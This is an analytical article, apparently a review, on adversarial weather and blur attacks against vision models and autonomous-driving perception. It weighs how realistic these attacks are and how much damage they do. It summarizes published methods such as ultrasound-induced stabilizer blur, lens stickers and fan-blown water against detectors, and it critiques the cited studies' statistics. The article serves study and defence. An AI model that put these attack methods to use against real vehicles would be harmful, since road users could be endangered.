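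A thin, uneven film of water can bend outlines smoothly too. A round drop instead acts as a strong lens and can show a tiny upside-down view of the scene. If the camera is focused on the road, the drop is also out of focus.

The larger difference is where the displacements fall. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bicycle that the model was supposed to recognize. On a handwritten digit, some displacements pointed in different directions along the same edge. Distortions from air and water would not be expected to follow the outlines of objects in this way. The unoptimized warps in ImageNet-UA, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 12 points, therefore approximate shimmer better than the optimized ones do.

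## Could optimized weather occur outdoors or be produced by someone?

Researchers often call optimized weather realistic, which may mean that the image looks natural to people, that the scene obeys physics, or that someone could produce the effect in front of a real camera. An image can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, FogFool's images look foggy, but many of the errors they cause come from a faint pattern that real fog would not contain.

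### Looking natural

Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether people can still recognize the objects in images from the eight main ImageNet-UA attacks at the medium setting. Raters chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, with four raters per label and a majority vote:

| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
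| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Elastic warp | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| All eight attacks | 91.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

The rest are probably wrong labels. If so, people mislabelled about 7% of the snowy images and almost none of the clean ones, so the snow occasionally misled people too. Some raters may have been guessing, because raters had instructions to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary.

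The study doesn't show that the snow looks natural, because nobody asked the raters about that. Their scores don't measure it either, since people did better on photographs covered in coloured polygons, which don't look like weather, than on snowy ones. The study's eight attacks don't include fog or blur.

Liu and colleagues compared their generated raindrops with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts. Two halves of a set of real raindrop photographs were 33.3 apart. When generated drops on the same scenes replaced the real drops in one half, the distance was 34.0. The two distances are very close, but the halves show different places, which may account for most of both distances. The distance for the same scenes without drops would show how much the drops affect the result.

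Researchers who judge realism by eye disagree. Schmalfuss and colleagues rated AdvHaze and a rain attack by Zhai and colleagues three out of three for realism, but Liu and colleagues write that images from both attacks often look unnatural.

### Obeying physics

Weather in a real scene has to pass at least four checks:

- **Depth:** Fog thickens with distance, and flakes disappear behind nearer objects.
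- **Time:** Each flake moves plausibly from one video frame to the next.
- **Wind:** Flakes close to each other drift in nearly the same direction.
- **Correlation:** Whatever the flakes have in common comes from the light and the air. Real flakes don't turn bright exactly where a neural network is sensitive.

| Attack | Depth | Time | Wind | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond-square, Perlin and FogFool fog | Fails | No motion defined | – | – |
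| AdvHaze, uniform | Passes | No motion defined | – | – |
| AdvHaze, uneven | Partly passes | No motion defined | – | – |
| ImageNet-UA snow | Fails | No motion defined | Passes if one filter draws all flakes | Fails |
| Rain with six shared parameters | Imitated with fine and coarse layers | No motion defined | Passes | Passes |
| Snow particles in a 3D scene | Passes | Passes for two frames | Not enforced | Fails |

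Most of these attacks alter single photographs. If an attacker ran them separately on each frame of a video, the snow would flicker. Schmalfuss and colleagues reviewed eight earlier weather attacks and found that only AdvHaze accounted for the scene's geometry and none was consistent over time. Their own test of consistency over time is lenient because it uses only two frames, and any two positions fit a flake that moves in a straight line at a steady speed. Adding a third frame would make the test stricter.

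Their attack doesn't enforce a shared wind either. It penalizes each flake for the size of its displacement, regardless of how its neighbours move. If 3,000 flakes all shift 10 centimetres to the left, as in a gust, the penalty is the same as if every second flake shifted to the right instead. The smoothness penalty that Xiao and colleagues used for warps would fix this, because it penalizes only differences between neighbours.

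But the attack can do most of its damage without breaking the rule about wind. In one test, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized only the flakes' starting positions and kept their natural motion. This changed the motion estimates by 7.39 pixels for RAFT and 8.64 for GMA. Starting positions alone therefore account for about 80% of the extra damage that the full attack does compared with random flakes for RAFT, and 85% for GMA. Any one flake could physically start in its chosen position, but thousands of flakes are very unlikely to all start in harmful ones.

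### Happening by chance

In ImageNet-UA, accuracy was 74.1% after 1,000 random tries per image and 7.2% after gradient search, which suggests that harmful settings are rare. If both searches used the same images, then in at least 66.9% of cases none of the random tries caused an error even though a harmful setting existed.

These numbers are averages over the eight attacks, of which only snow is weather. Kaufmann and colleagues name neither the model nor the budget, although their score normally refers to the medium setting. At that setting, the model can't have been an ordinary ResNet-50, because a single random draw per image already lowers ResNet-50's accuracy to about 56%, and the worst of 1,000 draws can't be better than that. Of the models with published scores for unoptimized attacks, only a small ConvNeXt-V2 scores above 74.1%, and gradient search lowered its accuracy to 12.2%, not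 7.2%. So the comparison used some other model, a milder budget, or a random search that didn't just take the worst of 1,000 draws. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact gap is hard to interpret.

Suppose the draws were independent. For an image that survives all of them, the "rule of three" limits how common failures can be. If a share p of all settings causes an error, the chance of seeing no error in 1,000 draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

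$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{1000}\approx\frac{3}{1000}=0.3\%$$

With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of the settings cause an error on that image. This is a weak guarantee for a camera, because at 30 frames per second a 0.3% failure rate would mean an error every 11 seconds on average.

The bound also applies only to images the program draws. ImageNet-UA's snow renderer has its own distribution of flakes, and real snow may be much heavier or stick to the lens. Consecutive real frames aren't independent, since a storm that causes an error in one frame probably causes one in the next.

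How often randomly drawn raindrops fool a classifier depends greatly on the generator that produces them. Before Liu and colleagues trained their generator to cause errors, only a small share of its drops misled a classifier. After that training, the best of five random draws fooled ResNet-50 on 51.2% of images.

Tests with real water give the most direct evidence. In Liu and colleagues' test with sprayed glass, 54% of the images in one set of traffic signs had at least one misleading frame in five seconds of video. If the video had 150 independent frames, a failure rate of about 0.5% per frame, including any errors caused by filming a screen, would produce this result. The true rate is probably higher, because errors tend to occur in consecutive frames and some signs are easier to misread than others.

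### Blur from a moving camera

Schmalfuss and colleagues write that "manipulating weather is clearly impossible" and present their snow as a test of worst-case conditions. An attacker would need to know the exact video frames in advance and put thousands of flakes in the right places. Blur is easier to produce because moving the camera is enough.

Guo and colleagues tested this with ABBA, their motion-blur attack. They gave up the uneven exposure weights, which a steadily moving camera can't produce, and made the object and the background move together. The attack then amounts to a direction and a distance for the camera. They tried it in AirSim, a simulator with a neighbourhood containing 70 cars, choosing for each car a view that the classifier got right. The simulated camera moved in a straight line and averaged the pictures it took on the way:

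| Blur | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Full ABBA, applied by computer | 97.6% | 83–90% |
| Movement of the simulated camera | 85.3% | 10–15% |

The camera movement worked well on the model it was optimized for and poorly on the others. The success rate on Inception-v3 may be partly due to the simulator. On real photographs, even-weighted blur fooled the same model only 36.4% of the time, so the simulated cars were probably easier to misclassify. Guo and colleagues don't report results for a random camera movement of the same length, which would have been a useful comparison.

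They also photographed a cup with a real phone, computed a harmful blur, and moved the phone in the computed direction during a longer exposure. Inception-v3 misclassified the cup in both the computed and the real blurred images. They show four more examples, but they adjusted the distance by trial and error and give no success rate. The examples show that such blurs can exist, but they don't show that the blurs are easy to produce.

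### Blur from sound

In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to blur a camera's images without touching the camera. Many cameras have a stabilizer, which measures shaking with tiny motion sensors and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. Sound at the right pitch makes the moving part of such a sensor vibrate, so the sensor registers motion that isn't there. The stabilizer then compensates for this false motion, which blurs the picture even though the camera is steady.

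The attacker controls only four numbers: a false acceleration along each of three axes and a false rotation. If the sensor wrongly reports a rotation of 0.5 radians per second during an exposure of 1/50 second, the picture turns by 0.01 radians. That smears a point 500 pixels from the centre over 5 pixels. Ji and colleagues searched for harmful values with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose which values to try next. The search needs only the detector's labels and confidence scores. It also favours weak blurs, which are easier to induce.

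In simulation, the attack hid every object that the five detectors had found in 400 driving images. This is less impressive than it sounds, since enough blur will hide almost anything. The road test is more informative. Ji and colleagues mounted a phone in a car, placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from it, and drove through four kinds of scenes at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour:

| Goal | Average success | Range over the four scenes |
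|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 98.3% | 95–100% |
| Create an object that isn't there | 43.7% | 17–76% |
| Change an object's label | 43.1% | 15–81% |

Each figure is the share of frames in a five-second video in which the attack succeeded. There was one video per goal and scene, so the 1,800 frames cover only 12 separate attempts. Ji and colleagues give no rates for the same drives without sound, so some of the hidden objects may have been hard to detect from a moving car anyway. They did not test an autonomous vehicle's built-in cameras, and they say it is unclear which products are at risk.

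Their simulation treats the false motion as steady. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), which simulates sound-induced blur to attack object trackers, instead treats it as a vibration. A vibrating camera slows down at both ends of its path, so it spends about 29% of the exposure in the two outermost 5% stretches of that path, compared with 10% for steady motion. The image then shows a double edge instead of an even smear. An attacker could therefore produce uneven exposure weights, ABBA's main advantage over ordinary blur, but only in this pattern. The shift is also limited, because stabilizers can typically move the image by only 1% to 3% of its width, while ABBA allowed shifts of up to 40%.

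If a camera has no stabilizer, sound has to shake the camera itself. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed a webcam to a speaker and filmed 100 images on a monitor while playing low tones. At the worst pitches, the detection rate of YOLO11, a widely used object detector, fell by nearly 10%. They suggest that low tones could work from further away than ultrasound, but their experiment didn't test this because the camera was attached to the speaker. Their detection rate is also the share of all detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, so confident false detections raise it.

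A motorized camera mount (a gimbal) can move much further than a stabilized lens. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound against gimbal cameras to make a tracking system follow the wrong target. It reports that this motion is much larger than typical blur, which limits how much digital stabilization can help. As a defence, it suggests comparing the motion in the video with the motion sensors' readings, since the two diverge under attack. Slowing the gimbal after an alarm made the attack less successful. Ji and colleagues suggest soundproofing the sensors, filtering their signals, or adding a microphone to detect the sound.

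### Drops and films on the lens

Someone who can reach the camera could put a sticker on its lens instead of using sound. Guesmi and colleagues describe their AdvRain patterns as stickers that imitate raindrops when placed on a lens. The patterns cut accuracy by more than 40%. Liu and colleagues cite semitransparent lens stickers as a simple and effective way to fool recognition systems.

A sticker on the lens is much more limited than a digital attack. Like a real drop, it is out of focus, so the camera can't capture fine patterns. It also stays the same while the scene changes, so one pattern has to work on many views. AdvRain's patterns come close to this, since each one is used for all images of a class, but a car's camera sees many classes at once.

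Someone with access to the lens might put a few drops on it rather than paint over it, because drops look like ordinary weather and a black image is easy to detect. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) calls attacks on the camera stealthy because they leave the object itself unaltered.

### Is an unlikely worst case worth measuring?

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance which attacks their systems will face. They give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. No such opponent controls the weather, so this argument applies better to attacks using stickers or sound than to snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues consider worst-case snow a more realistic test than pixel noise because it can change an image a great deal without looking like an attack.

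Rare failures also matter when many cameras are in use. A thousand cars with cameras running at 30 frames per second produce 108 million frames an hour, so a failure that affects one frame in a million would occur about 108 times an hour. A test with 1,000 random draws would almost certainly miss it.

Liu and colleagues object that synthetic rain and haze attacks sacrifice realism for strength and produce images that don't match real weather. Even with perfect rendering, the harmful weather could still be too unlikely to occur. Suppose an error requires 100 particular flakes each to land in the more harmful half of their possible positions. The chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and no fleet of cars would ever encounter it. Gradient search can't distinguish this case from the one-in-a-million failure, because it shows only that a harmful setting exists, not how likely it is.

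Choosing a model by its worst case can also mean accepting lower accuracy when perturbations aren't optimized. Training on L2 pixel attacks makes ResNet-50 more accurate against the optimized attacks of ImageNet-UA, but lowers its accuracy from 55.2% to 43.2% under the same attacks without optimization. The trained model loses fewer points to these random perturbations, but it is less accurate overall because its accuracy on clean images is only 56.1%, compared with 76.1% without the training.

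The worst case is therefore a reasonable measure when a person chooses the perturbation, as long as the search covers only what that person could produce, such as one sticker or four false motions. For natural weather, the share of realistic conditions that cause an error is more useful. Searching over a few shared settings, such as wind, density and drop size, comes closer to measuring this share than searching over thousands of separate flakes, because a harmful combination of a few settings is much more likely to occur.

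## How do these attacks affect the vision systems of cars?

A car's cameras can feed several neural networks at once. An object detector draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, a segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pavement, and in some designs a single network turns the image directly into a steering angle. The method of searching for harmful weather is the same for all of them, but the loss function differs.

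### Boxes, pixels and angles

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. An attacker can hide a pedestrian by pushing the score below the level at which the system reacts, or create a false pedestrian by raising the score of an empty patch of road. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, express both goals as a sum to minimize:

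$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_j L_j\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,T'_j\big)$$

Each T′ is a wrong output the attacker wants, such as a false label, a misplaced box or a low score. Each L measures how far the detector is from producing that output.

The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union with the true box, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is high enough, often at least 0.5 or 0.7. Suppose the test images contain four cars, and the detector's boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. At the three correct boxes, the share of boxes so far that are correct is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed fourth car counts as 0, so the average precision is 2.75 / 4, or 69%. If rain adds one false box with the highest confidence, the score drops to 44%, although the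 detector still finds the same three cars. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes, and benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the calculation.

For segmentation, the attack adds up the loss at every pixel:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_p L\big(f(A(x,\delta))_p,\,y_p\big)$$

This sum favours large areas. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high covers only 0.2% of an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so an attack gains far more by making the model label road as pavement than by making it miss the pedestrian. The standard score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), computes the overlap for each class and averages the results, so pedestrians count as much as road.

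A steering network predicts an angle instead of a class label, so the attack increases the difference between the angles the network predicts in clear weather and in fog.

### Rain against object detectors

To make rain, Zhai and colleagues scatter bright dots over 0.5% of the pixels of a black image and shift this image in small steps along one direction. They then add a weighted sum of the shifted copies to the photograph, so that each dot appears as a streak. The attack takes 20 steps along the gradient to adjust the dots' brightness, the shift and the weights of the copies. Each dot has its own weights, up to 0.3, so a dot of brightness 0.9 can brighten a pixel by as much as 0.27, or 69 of 255 levels. Like the snow attack in ImageNet-UA, this attack can strengthen the marks that cause errors and fade the others.

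They tested it on 7,480 street scenes from KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, and on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO. The target was Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, with a VGG16 network to extract its features. They then showed the same rainy images to versions of Faster R-CNN with four other feature networks:

| mAP on KITTI | Clean | Optimized rain | Best pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
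| VGG16 (attacked directly) | 74.6% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| MobileNet | 72.3% | 11.8% | 17.5% |
| ResNet50 | 75.8% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| ResNet101 | 78.1% | 17.8% | 23.1% |
| ResNet152 | 78.4% | 18.2% | 23.9% |

On COCO, mAP fell from 43.8% to 2.2%. Zhai and colleagues report no detection results for ordinary rain of the same strength, so it isn't clear how much of this drop the optimization caused.

They did run that control for image classifiers, and ordinary rain did a lot of harm. With the same area of streaks, ordinary rain fooled Inception-v3 on 45.5% of images and optimized rain on 98.6%. On three classifiers that the attack had not targeted, ordinary rain succeeded 42% to 44% of the time and optimized rain 50% to 63%. So most of the errors on those three came from the rain itself, not the optimization. The two kinds of rain had the same area of streaks but not necessarily the same brightness,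 which could account for part of the remaining gap. If detectors behave similarly, ordinary rain from this program would have cut their mAP substantially by itself. All five detectors also have the same basic design, which makes it easier for an attack to transfer between them.

For a physical test, Zhai and colleagues poured water from a watering can and used an electric fan to blow it in the computed direction. Faster R-CNN also made errors on the resulting pictures. They present this as an illustration and give no success rate or comparison with water falling in another direction.

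Weather can also combine with a different attack. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests adversarial patches, printed patterns that hide a person from a detector, on simulated roadside cameras in five kinds of weather. The patches worked best in foggy rain and on clear nights, with a success rate of 79% and an average precision of only 23% to 27%. *AdvSerial* did not optimize the fog or rain. Fog and rain make people harder to see even without a patch, so the low precision can't be due to the patches alone.

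### Segmentation and traffic signs

Pixel attacks on segmentation can be very selective. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) computed a single pattern for many images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. The pattern is meant to erase all pedestrians from the network's output and leave the rest unchanged. Another pattern makes the network output the layout of a different street. Published attacks that do the same with optimized weather are hard to find. Zhai and colleagues left segmentation to future work in 2020, and the later weather attacks covered here target classification, optical flow or vision-language models.

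*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) places clearly visible patches of snow on a traffic sign and adds more until the classifier misclassifies it. Someone could do this by hand with real snow, and it would look like ordinary winter weather. A useful comparison would be with the same amount of snow placed at random, since enough snow hides any sign.

Guesmi and colleagues offer a rough version of that comparison for drops on the lens, although with ordinary photographs rather than signs. One random arrangement of drops lowered accuracy by 3 points, another, suboptimal arrangement lowered it by 23, and the optimized arrangement lowered it by 60. Three arrangements are too few to show the average effect of random drops, but the difference between 3 and 23 points suggests that position matters a lot even without an attacker. The effect also depended on the object.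 With 40 optimized drops, the classifier still recognized 60% of parrots but only 4% of Walker hounds, which it could confuse with many other breeds of dog. Speed-limit signs that differ in a single digit may also be easy to confuse.

### Fog against steering

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, attacked two steering networks, AutoPilot and Comma AI. Their fog comes from CycleGAN, a pair of generative networks that learn to translate between two unmatched collections of pictures. One collection contained clear driving images and the other about 3,700 photographs taken in real fog around Zurich. During training they added a term that rewards fog for changing the steering angle:

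$$L_{\text{regress}}=\theta-\lVert N(G(x))-N(x)\rVert$$

N is the steering network, G is the fog generator, and θ is the smallest steering change the attack aims for, set at 0.5 radians (29 degrees). As the loss is written, θ is a constant that disappears from the gradient, so it has no effect on the search. The loss keeps falling as the steering error grows past 0.5 radians. For θ to act as a threshold, the loss would have to stop falling at zero.

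CycleGAN was also trained without this term, which provides something close to a control of equal strength. Ordinary generated fog changed the pixels by about 56 of 255 levels (root mean square), and the fog optimized against AutoPilot changed them by about 55. Yet AutoPilot's steering angles under the two fogs differed by an average of 1.09 radians, or 62 degrees. For Comma AI, the difference was 0.76 radians. AutoPilot's typical error on clear test images was about 0.2 radians.

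These figures compare the two fogs with each other, so they don't directly show how much ordinary fog changes the steering, but that can be estimated from another result. The optimized fog moved AutoPilot's angle by 1.81 radians and Comma AI's by 1.88, apparently measured from the angle in clear weather. If the average angles under the two fogs are only 1.09 radians apart for AutoPilot and 0.76 for Comma AI, ordinary fog must have moved AutoPilot's angle by at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians and Comma AI's by at least 1.12. So Machiraju and Balasubramanian's ordinary fog probably made both networks unusable on its own, and optimization made the errors worse.

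A generative network can also alter more than the fog, for example by smudging the edge of the road. Ten people judged whether the pictures looked real, and on average 48% of them accepted the optimized fog as real. Nobody asked them which way they would steer, so the study's assumption that the correct steering angle stayed the same is untested.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

An error of 62 degrees in the angle of the steering wheel turns the front wheels of an ordinary car by only about a fifteenth as much, or roughly 4 degrees. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the car follows a curve with a radius of about 37 metres. How long the error lasts matters at least as much as its size. At 36 kilometres per hour, the car would move 1.3 metres sideways within a second, possibly into the next lane, but only 3 millimetres in a single frame of 1/20 second.

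Tests on recorded images can't show how an attack affects a car's driving, because the next image is the same whatever the network does. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated car, and its actions determine what the camera records next. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the open-source simulator CARLA, using a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. One attack imitated the sound-induced blur of *Poltergeist*. They applied it to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames per second.

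CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
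| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Given these factors, a score of 36 on a completed route means two collisions with vehicles (0.6 × 0.6), and 18 means the car also hit a pedestrian. Interfuser's 70 means it completed the route but ran one red light. Without an attack it scored only 74, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

Continuous blur clearly and severely impaired both systems. The evidence on occasional blur is much weaker, since it consists of a few collisions on one route. The other results show that these scores are noisy. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image, Transfuser scored a perfect 100 when every fourth frame was affected but 21.6 when every eleventh was. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without it. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip covers something important. This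 is plausible, but ruling out chance would require repeated runs on many routes.

A driving system can get a low score without driving dangerously. When the strongest interference affected every frame, Transfuser drove only about 3 metres and scored 0.26, with no violations.

### Varying the weather in a simulator

The blur in that study had a fixed form. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *ANTI-CARLA*, instead searched for conditions that make a car fail. They varied cloud, rain, time of day and traffic density in CARLA, and tested a camera-based driving system called Learning by Cheating, which had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark. One search drew conditions at random. The other looked near any condition that had already caused trouble. Each ran 100 drives of 30 to 60 seconds in each of two simulated towns:

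| Share of drives | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, Town 3 | 17% | 27% |
| Failures, Town 5 | 13% | 21% |
| Collisions, Town 3 | 9% | 13% |
| Collisions, Town 5 | 7% | 10% |

The guided search found about 1.6 times as many failures as random search, a small gain compared with what gradient-based attacks achieve on single images. The real gain may be smaller, because the guided search returns to conditions where it has already succeeded and can count nearly the same failure several times. Traffic density also changed along with the weather, so weather may not explain every failure. In one that Ramakrishna and colleagues show, the car hit a pillar in a tunnel with no rain. Still, failures clustered in heavy rain and at dusk, and in heavy rain the car tended to drive into the vehicle ahead. The 13% to 17% failure rate under random search is more worrying, because those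 failures need no attacker.

In February 2026, researchers at the US standards agency NIST published a study that combines weather with altered or hidden stop signs. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and averaged the confidence of five detectors, all trained on COCO rather than on driving data. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance:

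$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the road's coefficient of friction. With a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the formula gives about 26 metres, and the study used 25.55 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues first ran 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then 1,056 more extreme ones. Nobody optimized the weather against the detectors. Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effect, and many of the other runs passed. These are the failures they describe in detail:

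| Stop sign | Weather | Confidence at 25.55 m | Stays above 0.75 from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear | 0 | 13.6 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Rain at night | Near 0 | 12.6 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind a tree | Heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
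| Altered colour and texture | Clear | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour and texture | Glare | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour and texture | Thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In these examples, the obstruction or alteration caused most of the loss in recognition, although the paper presents bad weather as making obstructions worse. Behind the ambulance, rain and darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. Glare made no visible difference to the altered sign, but that run put the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting the study treats as night elsewhere. Fog hid the altered sign almost completely at 25 metres, yet confidence became reliable earlier than in clear weather.

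In another respect, the test is too easy to pass in rain, because the stopping distance stayed at 25.55 metres in all the simulated runs. The same formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A run could therefore pass in rain although a real car would slide past the sign. Snow can cut a road's grip by half or more, according to *VLM-CASE* (2026).

Detecting the sign this late could make a real car miss the stop. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13.4 metres in one second, so if it recognizes the sign at 12 metres and needs a second to react, it passes the sign before braking. But the simulated car drove at constant speed and never braked, so the study measured confidence rather than missed stops. A system that reacts at a confidence below 0.75 would also start braking sooner.

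### Tracking over frames

Cars can use a tracker to predict where a detected object will be next, so missing it for a frame or two need not matter. Two road tests by Vassilev and colleagues show where this helps. In both, a human drove the car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person, and bad weather played no part. At about 10 miles per hour, the detectors recognized the sign from 28 metres, but their average confidence dropped sharply at about 10 metres and passed 0.75 again only at about 7. This lasted between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds, as the driver was slowing to around 5 miles per hour, and a tracker could have bridged the gap. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors missed the sign from 39 metres down to 19, almost two seconds of driving. Tracking can't help there because there was no earlier detection to continue from.

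Weather often makes a detector miss a car in many consecutive frames, because fog doesn't lift between one frame and the next. If the misses were independent, a detector that misses a car in 30% of frames would miss it five frames in a row only 0.24% of the time. An attacker who wants to hide a car from a tracker has to cause a long run of misses deliberately, with snow that stays convincing across many frames, and the snow attack on optical flow covers only two frames.

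### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves. Neither uses the camera image, so a lens sticker or a digital perturbation affects neither. In Sahu and colleagues' tests, Transfuser crashed even though only the cameras were attacked. A driving system with accurate lidar data can still rely too heavily on the camera image. Some information, such as the colour of a traffic light, is also available only from that image.

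The comparison in *ANTI-CARLA* is more favourable to lidar. Transfuser, which combines camera and lidar, had significantly fewer collisions than the camera-only system on the same 100 random drives. It failed more often overall, 23 times against 13, but most of the extra failures were timeouts. The two systems also differ in training and design, so lidar may not be the reason for these differences.

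Real fog also affects lidar, because droplets absorb and scatter the laser light. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (Shinde, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) simulated lidar in fog with different mixtures of droplet sizes and found accuracies of up to about 99% for cars but as low as 73% for pedestrians. Tests that attack only the camera therefore give best-case results for systems that combine camera and lidar. A simulator has to degrade all the sensors together to represent weather.

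*Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) tests camera and lidar fusion in real-world bad weather and under an attack on the camera. The attack is weaker than its stated budget of 76 brightness levels suggests. It takes four steps of one level each, so it can't change a pixel by more than 4 levels unless it starts from random noise.

### Fallback controllers

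A car that notices its vision is failing can slow down or stop. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to a safety controller that limits its actions. The controller also made Interfuser too cautious to finish the route in normal conditions.

They also built a small network that compares three overlapping camera views and two consecutive frames to detect an attack, so that a backup controller could park the car. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but they had trained it on the same three attacks. They left the backup controller to future work. The network raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, which by the rule of three puts the false alarm rate below about 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, a rate just under that limit would still mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds, so a car would need to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping.

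A milder response is to make the detector more sensitive. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather to recover objects that a fixed threshold would miss, though this also produces more false detections. The method suits ordinary fog, which lowers confidence gradually, but it would do little against an attack that pushes a pedestrian's confidence score close to zero.

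### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems contain a vision-language model, which can describe the scene or explain a decision. There seem to be no optimized weather attacks on these systems yet. Hu and colleagues optimized rain to attack general models, and the closest work on driving uses either ordinary weather or nearly invisible changes.

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) edits driving images to show fog, rain or snow and asks models questions about them. PaliGemma-3B changed its answers with the weather, while Moondream-2B gave the same answers regardless. The right answer to a question about headlights or speed depends on the weather, so Moondream-2B's stable output is a fault here, although stability is a good sign in most of this research. The models also did better on night scenes than on clear days, probably because "yes" is usually the right answer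 to such questions at night. A model can therefore score well without using much information about the weather, and an attack that changes the weather in the image would then appear to fail.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He et al., 2026) attacks models that turn images and language into driving actions. It uses a generative network to make changes that people can hardly see, and reports much worse driving on recorded data and in the CARLA simulator. The attacker needs gradients from the part of the model that processes the image, but not from the part that plans the route. A weather renderer could use the same gradients, so the lack of weather attacks on these models is weak evidence of how well they would resist such attacks.

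## Do defences built for other attacks hold against unseen weather attacks?

Most published defences against adversarial examples train a model on small pixel changes, not on weather. In tests on image classifiers, this training gave partial protection against optimized snow but no substantial protection against optimized fog. Random augmentation gave a little protection against both.

Most of the evidence comes from the two versions of ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that is also the source of many attacks in earlier sections. In both versions, defenders are not supposed to train on the test attacks. A held-out attack is one that the defender never used in building the model.

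### A score relative to a defender who knew the attack

Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret by itself. If a model labels 40% of foggy images correctly, the defence may be poor, or the fog may be so thick that no model could do better. In the 2020 version of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore compared each model with models whose defender had known the attack. For every attack A and budget ε, they found the best accuracy that adversarial training on A itself could reach, the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). They then scored a model M over six budgets:

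$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

UAR stands for unforeseen adversarial robustness. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained on the attack. For fog, the six reference accuracies run from 85.8% at the smallest budget to 64.7% at the largest and add up to 449.6. A model that scored 60%, 40%, 20%, 5%, 0% and 0% against fog at the same budgets would have a UAR of 100 × 125 / 449.6, or about 28.

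The six budgets differ from attack to attack. Each range starts where a model trained on the attack is still almost as accurate as on clean images. It ends where that model drops below 25% accuracy or where the images start to confuse people. Fog-trained models never came near 25%, so the fog range probably ends where the images start to confuse people. According to OpenAI's 2019 summary of the work, the researchers use a wide range because a narrow one can reverse the conclusion about which model is more robust.

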